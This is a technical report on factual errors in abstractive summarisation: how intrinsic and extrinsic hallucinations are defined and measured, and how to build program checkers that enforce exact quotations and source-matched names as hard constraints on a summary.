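# Intrinsic and extrinsic factual errors in generated text, and enforcing hard constraints between a document and its summary

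## The task, the training methods and a worked example

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text, the source document, while keeping its main information. Current systems use language models, neural networks that generate text piece by piece. Their summaries usually read well but can still be wrong about the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source, from extrinsic errors, which add something the source does not support. For that study, annotators checked one-sentence summaries that four systems of the time had generated from BBC articles, and found one or both kinds of error in more than 70% of them.

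Some of these errors break a rule that a program can test. A news publisher might require, for instance, that every passage in quotation marks occur word for word in the source document. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule for names, requiring every person, place or organisation in the summary to occur in the source document. The task is to build a system that generates a short text from a source document and never releases a text that breaks the rule. The guarantee is the hardest part, because a language model, unlike an ordinary software component, can return different texts in response to the same request (*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, 2026).

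### The Elm Street example

An invented news item serves as the source document from here on:

> The council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Elm Street bridge. "We cannot wait for another winter," said Dana Ruiz, the city engineer. Paul Okafor, who owns a shop nearby, said, "We will lose half our customers."

An acceptable summary would be: "The council voted to close the Elm Street bridge. 'We cannot wait for another winter,' said Ruiz." The following five sentences are faulty.

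- (A) The council voted to keep the bridge open.
- (B) The bridge was built in 1931.
- (C) Ruiz said "We cannot survive another winter."
- (D) "We cannot wait for another winter," said Okafor.
- (E) Ruiz said "The steel is rusted through."

Sentence A reverses the outcome of the vote, and B adds a date that appears nowhere in the item. C changes a word inside the quotation marks. D quotes accurately but names the wrong speaker, and E attributes an entirely invented remark to Ruiz.

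Real systems make mistakes much like C, D and E. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public-service broadcasters, had journalists from 22 media organisations grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) outlines the project, and the full report by the EBU and BBC describes individual cases. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks, which is the fault in sentence C. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to Volodymyr Zelensky, as D does with Ruiz and Okafor. Gemini stated that Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but the journalists could not find the phrase in the source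 Gemini cited.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. An earlier BBC study, reported by Nieman Lab, found that 13% of the quotations sourced from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The two figures do not show a trend, because the earlier study counted quotations and the later one counted answers. Both studies are also old for this field, as the answers in the later one date from May and June 2025. The assistants were also searching the web, which is harder than summarising one supplied document.

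### Copying and rephrasing

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, describe two broad approaches to summarisation. An extractive method assembles the summary from passages of the source document, usually whole sentences. An abstractive method may use words and phrases that the source does not contain. An extractive summary of the Elm Street item could be its first sentence; an abstractive one could be "The Elm Street bridge will close after a 7–2 vote." In medicine, where a slight change of wording can matter, the *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) uses "extractive" only for summaries that reproduce exact phrases from the patient's notes, with no inference or rewording.

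See and colleagues note that copying large chunks of text ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but a system that can only copy cannot paraphrase or generalise. Systems that rephrase can introduce errors of their own. One of the test articles reported that Nigeria's new president was confident his administration could thwart criminals and others contributing to the country's instability. The baseline abstractive model wrote instead that the administration was confident it could destabilise Nigeria's economy.

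The quotation rule lets the system rephrase text outside quotation marks but requires it to copy exactly inside them. A purely extractive system that copied only whole sentences would satisfy the rule almost automatically, but its summaries would be clumsier and longer. Copying alone is not enough, though, because sentence D copies Ruiz's words exactly and still has a problem.

### Generating text one token at a time

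A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; in the examples here, each word counts as one token. Given the source document and the tokens generated so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose that a summary so far reads: Ruiz said "We cannot. The model might then give "wait" a probability of 0.80 and "survive" 0.15, with 0.05 spread over everything else. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

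The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In the notation of Korbak and colleagues, c is the source document, x is the output, and a(x|c) is the probability that the original model, before any further training, assigns to x given c.

A decoding method turns these probabilities into text. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the example about 15 runs in 100 would continue with "survive" and head towards sentence C. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, here "wait". This can miss texts that have a less probable first token but are more probable overall. If "The" opens a summary with probability 0.6 and its best continuation, "council", has probability 0.4, the pair has probability 0.24. If "Ruiz" opens it with probability 0.4 and "said" follows with probability 0.9,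 that pair has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it has already chosen "The". Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps only the most probable few. See and colleagues kept four partial texts at each step.

Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text, which may not be faithful, meaning supported by the source document. Maynez and colleagues note that models of their period could assign a reasonable likelihood to a summary inconsistent with its source. If the invented numbers above were swapped, so that "survive" had 0.80, greedy decoding would produce sentence C every time.

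### Learning from reference summaries

The probabilities come from training. In likelihood training, the model receives many source documents, each with a reference summary written by a person, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make those summaries as probable as possible. *BRIO* (2022) calls this the standard training algorithm for abstractive summarisers. See and colleagues trained their summariser on 287,226 article-summary pairs from the websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The articles averaged 781 tokens and the summaries 56.

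In practice the optimiser minimises a loss, a number that is small when the model does well. Write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the tokens of the reference summary and π for the model in training. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −[ log π(r₁ | c) + log π(r₂ | r₁, c) + … + log π(rₙ | r₁ … rₙ₋₁, c) ]

Each term is larger when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. If the reference summary has "wait" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.80, the term is 0.22 (with natural logarithms); at 0.15 it would be 1.90. Training therefore raises the probability of "wait" and, since the probabilities must add up to 1, lowers those of "survive" and the other tokens. During training, the preceding tokens always come from the reference summary, but in use there is no such summary, so the model continues from the tokens it has produced.

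### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning scores complete texts instead of comparing tokens one by one. The model generates a text, a program or another model assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes texts with a high reward more probable. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, generated two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and used the greedy summary's reward as a baseline. Training makes the sampled summary more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Suppose the reward is 1 for obeying the quotation rule and 0 for breaking it. If the greedy summary contains "wait" and scores 1, and the sampled summary is sentence C and scores 0, the update lowers the probability of C. If both obey the rule, their rewards are equal and the update changes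 nothing. The method suits such rules because the reward can be any number that a program computes. Likelihood training needs a loss with a slope that the optimiser can follow, and a yes-or-no score for a finished text has no such slope. Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, as the reward.

Further training of either kind can damage what the model already does well. Researchers measure how far a model has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same texts, it is

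KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. In plain words: draw texts from p, ask of each how many times more probable it is under p than under q, and average the logarithms of the answers. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

In the earlier example, the word after "We cannot" can be "wait", "survive" or any other word, with all other words counted as one outcome. The original model a gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If training changes them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the divergence of the trained model π from the original, KL(π‖a), is about 0.09. The order matters, since KL(a‖π) is about 0.14. A common precaution in reinforcement learning is to subtract KL(π‖a), multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. This KL penalty lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original distribution,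 and a larger β lowers it more.

### Hard constraints and preferences

After that training step, the model produces a wrong word in 5% of samples, down from 20%. Because the training only makes the right word more likely, a publisher who wants no altered quotations needs a hard constraint, which is a rule that every output must satisfy.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard constraint formally. Let b(x,c) be a checker, a program that returns 1 if output x satisfies the constraint for source document c and 0 otherwise. A model p obeys the hard constraint if b(x,c) = 1 for every x with p(x|c) > 0. Any text that violates the constraint must therefore have a probability of exactly zero, even if its probability was already small.

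That definition alone allows some useless solutions. For example, a system that answered every Elm Street request with "The council voted" would meet the constraint because it would never misquote anyone. Kim and colleagues therefore also require the ideal model to have the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all models that obey the constraint. This ideal model gives texts that break the constraint a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor. In the three-way example, if only "wait" keeps the quotation intact, its probability becomes 1, and the divergence from the original model is 0.22.

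*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses the term differently. Under its instructions for sorting constraints, a requirement is hard if a program can verify it with a clear yes or no, such as "exactly 100 words", and soft if it needs human judgement, such as an emotional tone. By this definition, a constraint is hard even when the model often breaks it. Here, "hard" has the stricter meaning used by Kim and colleagues, in which a hard constraint is never broken.

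The simplest way to get accurate quotations is to ask for them in the prompt, and this largely works with recent models. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim in their answers. A program then checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and small formatting differences. All 1,065 quotations from claude-opus-5 passed, as did all 682 from gemini-3.8-flash. The pass rate was 69.0% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 66.2% for gpt-4.1-mini. The researchers write that "an instruction is not a guarantee", and this applies even to the models with perfect scores, since the prompt does not make it impossible for them to misquote on other questions.

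An exact quotation also doesn't guarantee that the claim beside it is supported. Claude-opus-5 supplied at least one genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. A language model judged the support, and it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. Claims usually fell short because they included details that their quotations did not cover. For example, one answer advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the attached quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning a week. The missing details were often in the guideline sections, and when Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections again, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

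## Sorting errors: what contradicts the source and what adds to it

A sentence can be partly right and partly wrong, so annotators who check summaries usually mark spans (runs of consecutive words). Maynez and colleagues treat a span as an error if the source document does not support it. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. Most researchers call unsupported spans "hallucinations". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain the term in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. In psychology, a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text similarly seems to be based on a source when it is not.

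### Three questions for each span

An annotator can sort the errors in a summary by asking up to three questions about each span.

1. Does the source document support it? If so, the span is faithful.
2. If not, does it misuse something in the source document or bring in something new? Misuse makes the error intrinsic, and new material makes it extrinsic.
3. Is it true in the world? The annotator usually needs other sources to answer this, and records the answer separately, because it does not change the label from question 2.

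The five faulty sentences about the Elm Street bridge come out as follows.

| Sentence | Unsupported span | What went wrong | Type | True in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "to keep the bridge open" | reverses the outcome of the vote | intrinsic | no, if the item is accurate |
| B | "built in 1931" | adds a date | extrinsic | possibly; city records would settle it |
| C | "survive" | changes a word in Ruiz's remark | intrinsic | no, if the item quotes her correctly |
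| D | "said Okafor" | gives Ruiz's remark to another speaker | intrinsic | no, if the item names the right speaker |
| E | "The steel is rusted through" | adds a remark | extrinsic | possibly; Ruiz may have said it elsewhere |

Sentence C is the hardest to classify. Its error is intrinsic because it misreports a remark by Ruiz, replacing "wait" with "survive". An annotator who looked only at the word "survive", which doesn't appear in the item, might call it new material. E is extrinsic because the item contains no remark about steel that E could have distorted. An editor can therefore correct C by restoring "wait", but has to delete E.

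Question 3 distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy. If the Elm Street item misreported a 6–3 vote as 7–2, a summary that repeated "7 to 2" would be faithful to the item but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, includes an example of the opposite case. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

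Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers measure "factual correctness" against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness. Whether a statement counts as an error also depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that has read the passage replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might accept it because it is true.

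### Two definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic

Question 2 follows Maynez and colleagues, who sort errors by where the material comes from. They call an error intrinsic if it misrepresents terms or concepts from the document, and extrinsic if it introduces material that the document does not contain. Ji and colleagues instead call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if a reader can neither confirm nor refute it from the source.

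Later work often reuses the contradiction test. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (Afzal, Vladika and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a document about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic error, and one that adds a flood contains an extrinsic error. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes the same distinction.

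Both definitions give the same labels for A, B, D and E, but they give different labels for an example from Maynez and colleagues. The source article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. It names Boris Johnson as the current mayor and Labour's Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues label this phrase intrinsic, in line with the definition based on origin, because the system wrongly combined Khan's name and the office of mayor, which both come from the article. The phrase is extrinsic under the contradiction test, because the article does not say whether Khan was mayor before Johnson.

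The opposite disagreement can also arise, when an error contradicts the source with a word that does not occur there. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source gives 2019. They call the error intrinsic, but an annotator who sorted strictly by origin could call it extrinsic because "2021" is not in the source. The word "survive" in sentence C raises the same difficulty.

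From here on, this report calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds to the source without contradicting it. A misquoted or misattributed remark counts as contradicting the remark in the source. The Ebola date is therefore intrinsic, and the phrase about Khan is extrinsic even though every part of it came from the article. This test suits automatic checking. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes intrinsic errors as often easier to detect, because a program can sometimes find the contradiction by comparing the summary with the source. That comparison would find no contradiction in the phrase about Khan.

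### Newer meanings

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" took on further meanings when researchers applied them to chatbots, which often answer questions without a source document. *HalluLens* defines an extrinsic error as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic error as one inconsistent with the input, including statements that the input merely fails to support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe intrinsic errors as contradicting the user's prompt and extrinsic errors as contradicting the training data or external reality. As an example of an intrinsic error, they report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

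Sentence B, "The bridge was built in 1931", changes category from one definition to the next.

| Definition | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misuses source material | brings in new material | extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | the source neither confirms nor refutes it | extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | contradicts the input or lacks support in it | is inconsistent with the training data | intrinsic |
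| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the prompt | contradicts training data or external reality | extrinsic if false, no error if true |

Some definitions combine these meanings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an extrinsic error as text that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. If a summariser adds a true date from its training data, the date meets only the second condition.

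Liu and colleagues try to unify the competing definitions. Whoever designs a test must state which body of facts counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A truth function T then labels each claim k in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(k) = false for at least one claim.

In their summarisation example, a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, according to the source article. The summary gives the revenue correctly but states that the company exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised its strong performance. When the article is the only accepted truth, T returns "true" for the revenue and "false" for the other two claims.

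Under this scheme, sentence B would be "unknown" and so not a hallucination. However, the example also stipulates that the article is a complete description of the events. An annotator who took that literally could conclude that anything missing from the article did not happen, and so label many additions "false" instead of "unknown". For a summariser that must not add anything, counting "unknown" claims separately is safer than relying on how annotators interpret "complete".

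Benchmarks from 2026 vary in the same way. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows *HalluLens* and classifies all of RAGTruth, a set of answers with errors marked word by word, as a test of intrinsic errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) pools nine test sets of human-marked spans from six datasets, including RAGTruth and 2,000 summaries adapted from the outputs that Maynez and colleagues collected.

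Other researchers use narrower labels. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has a language model judge summaries of financial texts against ten categories. Sentence D fits "entity swap", which covers facts attributed to the wrong entity, and sentence A is close to a "negation flip". B and E look like "detail fabrication". The altered quotation in C has no obvious place on the list, so a publisher who adopted the list would need to add a category for it.

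### The 2020 annotation study

For the study mentioned at the start, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. The reference summary for each article is the introductory sentence its journalist wrote.

Each of the four systems summarised every article. PTGEN, by See and colleagues, can copy words from the source. TConvS2S uses a convolutional neural network. TranS2S and BertS2S are Transformers, the design behind today's language models. TranS2S starts from random parameters, while BertS2S starts from BERT, a model trained on a large amount of general text.

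Including the reference summaries, this made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read each pair, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. Each figure in the table is a percentage of one system's summaries.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either or both | Extrinsic, but the summary was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
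| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists (references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

A summary enters the intrinsic column only if all three annotators marked the same word in it as intrinsic, and the extrinsic column works the same way. If two annotators label "former" as intrinsic and the third labels it as extrinsic, the word counts towards neither column. A summary with an agreed error of each kind appears in both columns, so the two add up to more than the number of summaries with either or both kinds of error.

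This rule filters out the quirks of individual annotators, but it also makes the figures low estimates, because a summary in which only two annotators saw an error counts as faithful. In a follow-up that checked whether summaries were factually true, Maynez and colleagues used 1,869 system summaries with at least one marked error, while the table implies only about 1,530 out of 2,000. The larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked, and it would raise the share with an error from 77% to 93%.

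Sorting errors by type was harder for the annotators than looking up facts. They agreed fairly well on which words were faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On whether a summary was true, their kappa was between 0.88 and 0.91.

Of the journalists' summaries, 73.1% contained extrinsic errors, a larger share than for any of the four systems. This is because the dataset uses the introduction of a BBC article as its summary. The introduction often gives details that the article below it does not repeat, and the annotators compared it only with that article. A system trained on such pairs learns to add details as well.

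Even the journalists' intrinsic errors can be true. An article might mention Barack Obama and the US presidency without stating that he held the office. A journalist who then writes "President Obama" commits an intrinsic error by this study's definition, because both the title and the name come from the article.

The models' ranking on extrinsic errors also depends on whether one counts faulty summaries or faulty words. PTGEN had the smallest share of summaries with extrinsic errors, but its marked spans were longer. The annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, against 9,302 for BertS2S.

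In the follow-up, three annotators judged whether each summary was true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. In the table, the figure is about 94% across the four systems, from just under 90% for BertS2S to more than 96% for PTGEN.

Two features of the method raise these percentages. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, and they judged each summary as a whole, so one false addition made it count as false even if its other additions were true. For example, a summary by a fifth system, which the study left out of the human evaluation, correctly added that the London election was in 2016 but called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". The share of individual added details that were false may therefore have been lower than 90%.

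### Error rates of recent models

Today's models make far fewer errors on comparable tasks, though the newer figures come from different articles and judges. Vectara, which sells software for detecting such errors, runs a public leaderboard. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate excludes articles it declines to summarise.

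In the first results from this version of the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Only second-hand figures are available for March 2026. Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

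A separate leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses a language model as the judge and shows it summaries annotated by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

The drop from over 70% in 2020 reflects differences in how the systems were trained and tested, as well as progress. The older systems learned from BBC introductions full of added details, while Vectara instructs its models to use only the given passage. But a current model may write several sentences about a long document, which gives it more chances to make errors than a single sentence about a news article. Vectara's rates also come from a different judge, a classifier that makes its own mistakes.

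Neither leaderboard publishes separate rates for contradictions and additions. A model that reverses the outcome of a vote can score the same as one that adds a correct date, so a publisher cannot tell from the rates which kind of error to expect from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

*AraHalluEval* (2025) comes closer to separating errors by type. Its human annotators sorted errors in Arabic summaries, and fabrication and context inconsistency were the most common kinds for all the models tested. Judging by their names, these appear to correspond to extrinsic and intrinsic errors respectively, though the benchmark uses its own categories.

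*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the terms intrinsic and extrinsic to errors that its method provokes on purpose. Extrinsic errors were generally more severe, with a mean score of 83.30 on technology topics, against 72.26 for intrinsic errors. The paper attributes this to how easily a prompt can produce extrinsic errors, either by loosening the instruction to stay with the source or by asking for detail that the source does not contain. The scores do not measure how often errors occur in normal use, but they suggest that asking for a fuller summary of a short document may lead the model to add details that are not in the source.

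*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 question instances, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two. In 62 cases, GPT-5 gave information that the experts had left out of their answers, all of it supported by the paper. Answering a set question about a paper is a narrower task than summarising it, and a model with an error rate of a few per cent could still make no errors in 75 instances.

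### Whether true additions are errors

Suppose that the Elm Street bridge really was built in 1931. Researchers disagree about whether sentence B is then still a fault.

Maynez and colleagues consider additions to the source acceptable if they "lead to better summaries that are factual", judged against background knowledge as well as the document. They argue that people draw on what they already know when they write summaries, and that readers often benefit. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to take account of that audience. They also acknowledge that the field had no consensus on whether to allow such additions. Allowing them makes a modest difference in their data. 26.9% of the BertS2S summaries were faithful, and including those that were unfaithful but true raises the share of acceptable summaries to 34.7%.

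Under a strict reading, every unsupported statement is an error, even if it is true. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* takes this position for tasks tied to an input, such as translation and faithful summarisation, but notes that what counts as an error depends on the task. Ji and colleagues accept that a true addition can make a text more informative, but report that most of the literature treats additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. They describe tolerance as very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a system also has to keep the user engaged.

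Vectara's prompt is stricter than either position: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Even the statement that the council approved the closure by a margin of five votes would break these instructions, although Maynez and colleagues would count it as supported because it follows from "7 to 2".

The main argument for strictness is that additions take more work to check. An editor can check a faithful summary against a single document, but has to consult another source for each addition, because a false date looks just like a true one. In the 2020 study, most summaries with additions were false. That proportion is probably lower for current models, which store more facts, but those facts can be out of date. *HalluLens* gives the example of a model, trained on data up to September 2023, that names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics. This was correct when the training data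 ended but wrong after the Paris Games. A summariser that adds "the current mayor" from its training data could be wrong for the same reason.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes how annotators label FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries by ten models. They mark a statement as "benign" if world knowledge supports it but the article does not contain it, "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or is otherwise unsupported, and "questionable" if the case is unclear. A publisher who keeps these labels can later forbid benign additions without annotating the summaries again.

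The tolerant view suits background briefings and explainers for readers new to a subject, as long as someone checks the additions. The strict view suits texts that people will use in place of the original, such as summaries of medical notes, contracts or minutes. It also suits any system that publishes without human review.

A publisher with the Elm Street rule has chosen the strict view for quotations. Ruiz may well have told another newspaper that the steel was rusted through, in which case the tolerant view could accept sentence E. But the checker b(x,c) receives only the summary x and the source document c, so it returns 0 for E regardless of what she said elsewhere. To allow that quotation, a publisher has to add the other interview to c.

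## Writing a constraint that a program can check

A program can't test "Do not invent anything" by comparing strings, because even a correct summary contains words that the source lacks. The checker b(x,c) has to test narrower rules, and three are practical: every quotation occurs in the source, every name occurs in the source, and every number occurs in the source or follows from it by arithmetic. Multiplying the results of the three checkers gives a combined checker that returns 1 only if the summary passes all of them.

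Names and numbers deserve their own checks because summarisers often get them wrong. According to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), summarisers at the time made most of their errors in names, numbers and pronouns, and fewer in negations.

A checker can reject a correct summary (a false alarm) or accept a faulty one (a miss), and most design choices reduce one error but increase the other. If the system can generate another summary, a false alarm uses some extra computing time, while a miss puts a misquotation into print. The stricter option is therefore usually better for a publisher.

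### Quotations

The simplest quotation checker returns 1 if every string between quotation marks in the summary is a substring (an unbroken run of characters) of the source document. It rejects the correct sentence 'Ruiz said, "We cannot wait for another winter."' because the summary has a full stop before the closing quotation mark where the news item has a comma. A more usable checker works as follows.

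1. Extract the quotations from both texts. Return 0 if a quotation mark in the summary has no partner.
2. In every quotation, replace curly apostrophes with straight ones, line breaks with spaces, and capitals with small letters.
3. Delete any comma or full stop at the end of each quotation in the summary.
4. Return 1 if every quotation in the summary occurs, as a run of whole words, inside a single quotation in the source document. Otherwise return 0.

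Step 1 depends on the typography. German texts open quotations with a low mark, so a program that looks only for English quotation marks finds no quotations in them and accepts everything. British newspapers often use single quotation marks, and the closing mark is the same character as the apostrophe in "can't".

If the program ignores capitals, a summary can start a quotation in the middle of its own sentence, as in: Ruiz said that "we cannot wait for another winter". But the program will occasionally miss an error, because it treats "US" and "us" as the same word.

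Step 4 requires whole words because "win" is part of "winter", so a checker that matched parts of words would accept a summary in which Ruiz called the vote a "win". It also requires the match to be inside a quotation, because a source document contains the reporter's words as well as the speaker's. The simplest checker would accept a summary in which Ruiz said the city had to "close the Elm Street bridge", although that phrase is the reporter's.

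ChatGPT made a similar mistake in the EBU study. It attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, who had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only the first word. Step 4 rejects the three-word phrase, but a checker that deleted all quotation marks from such a report before comparing would find the phrase and accept it.

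This strictness causes some false alarms. If the item had read "We cannot wait," said Ruiz, "for another winter," the checker would reject a summary that joined the two halves. It also rejects every translated quotation. A speech transcript has no quotation marks around the speaker's words, so the program has to search the whole text instead.

The checker can also accept a misattributed quotation when one quotation contains another. Suppose Okafor had said, "My father told me 'never trust that bridge' when I was a boy." The checker would accept a summary stating that Okafor said "never trust that bridge", because the words occur inside his remark, even though they are his father's. A publisher can catch this error by listing inner quotations separately and sending any summary that uses one to an editor.

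The steps above reject any ellipsis or square bracket that the source doesn't contain. Many editors allow both, but a model could use either to get around the rule. If the checker split a quotation at its ellipsis and looked for the pieces in order, "We … wait for another winter" would pass with the meaning reversed. "We cannot wait … lose half our customers" would also pass if the pieces could come from different speakers. If the checker skipped bracketed words and searched for the rest in the same way, it would accept "We cannot [survive] another winter", which is sentence C with two brackets added.

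It is safer to check every quotation than to exempt those of one or two words, because one invented word can do as much damage as an invented sentence. Checking short quotations can cause false alarms on film titles and words used ironically, which also appear in quotation marks. The system can avoid some of these by writing titles in italics.

The checker would accept sentence C if it were written without quotation marks, as "Ruiz said they could not survive another winter". Generated text can also omit the marks from genuine quotations. The US broadcaster NPR, which took part in the EBU study, criticised Perplexity for not using them to separate direct quotations from paraphrase.

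### Names

The second checker needs a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used one to define a measure called precision-source:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here N(h) is the number of named entities in the generated summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those with a match in the source document. If a summary of the Elm Street item names Ruiz, Okafor and an invented Mayor Lee, its precision-source is 2/3.

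In the test sets of two news datasets, Nan and colleagues found a precision-source of 96.6% for the reference summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 79.3% for those in XSum, the BBC collection whose summaries often give details missing from the article. A name checker would therefore reject many summaries that journalists wrote. For *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), annotators labelled the entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles and divided those the article didn't support into true and false ones. The checker would reject a name missing from the article in either case.

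The result also depends on what counts as a match. Nan and colleagues ignore capitalization and accept a name if any word in it, other than very common words such as "the", occurs in the source. This lets "Barack Obama" match an article that mentions only "Obama". The rule suits a measure of average quality but is too loose for a hard constraint. It would accept "Dana Okafor", a person who doesn't exist, and "Zac Goldwin", the misspelt name of the London candidate from the 2020 annotation study.

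An exact comparison is too strict, because it rejects "Ruiz" when the source has "Dana Ruiz". A reasonable compromise is to require all the words of a name in the summary to appear in a single name in the source. "Ruiz" then passes, but "Dana Okafor" and "Zac Goldwin" do not. The checker also needs a list of abbreviations and their equivalents, or it will reject "UN" when the source has "United Nations".

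Turning precision-source into a hard constraint means requiring a score of exactly 1. A summary with no names, such as "Officials have made a decision about transport", has no score at all, because the formula divides zero by zero. If the rule is that every name must occur in the source, this summary passes, since it contains no name that could break the rule. Korbak and colleagues close this loophole with a second condition. Writing NER(·) for the set of named entities in a text, they define

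b(x,c) = 1 if |NER(x)| ≥ 4 and NER(x) ⊆ NER(c), and 0 otherwise.

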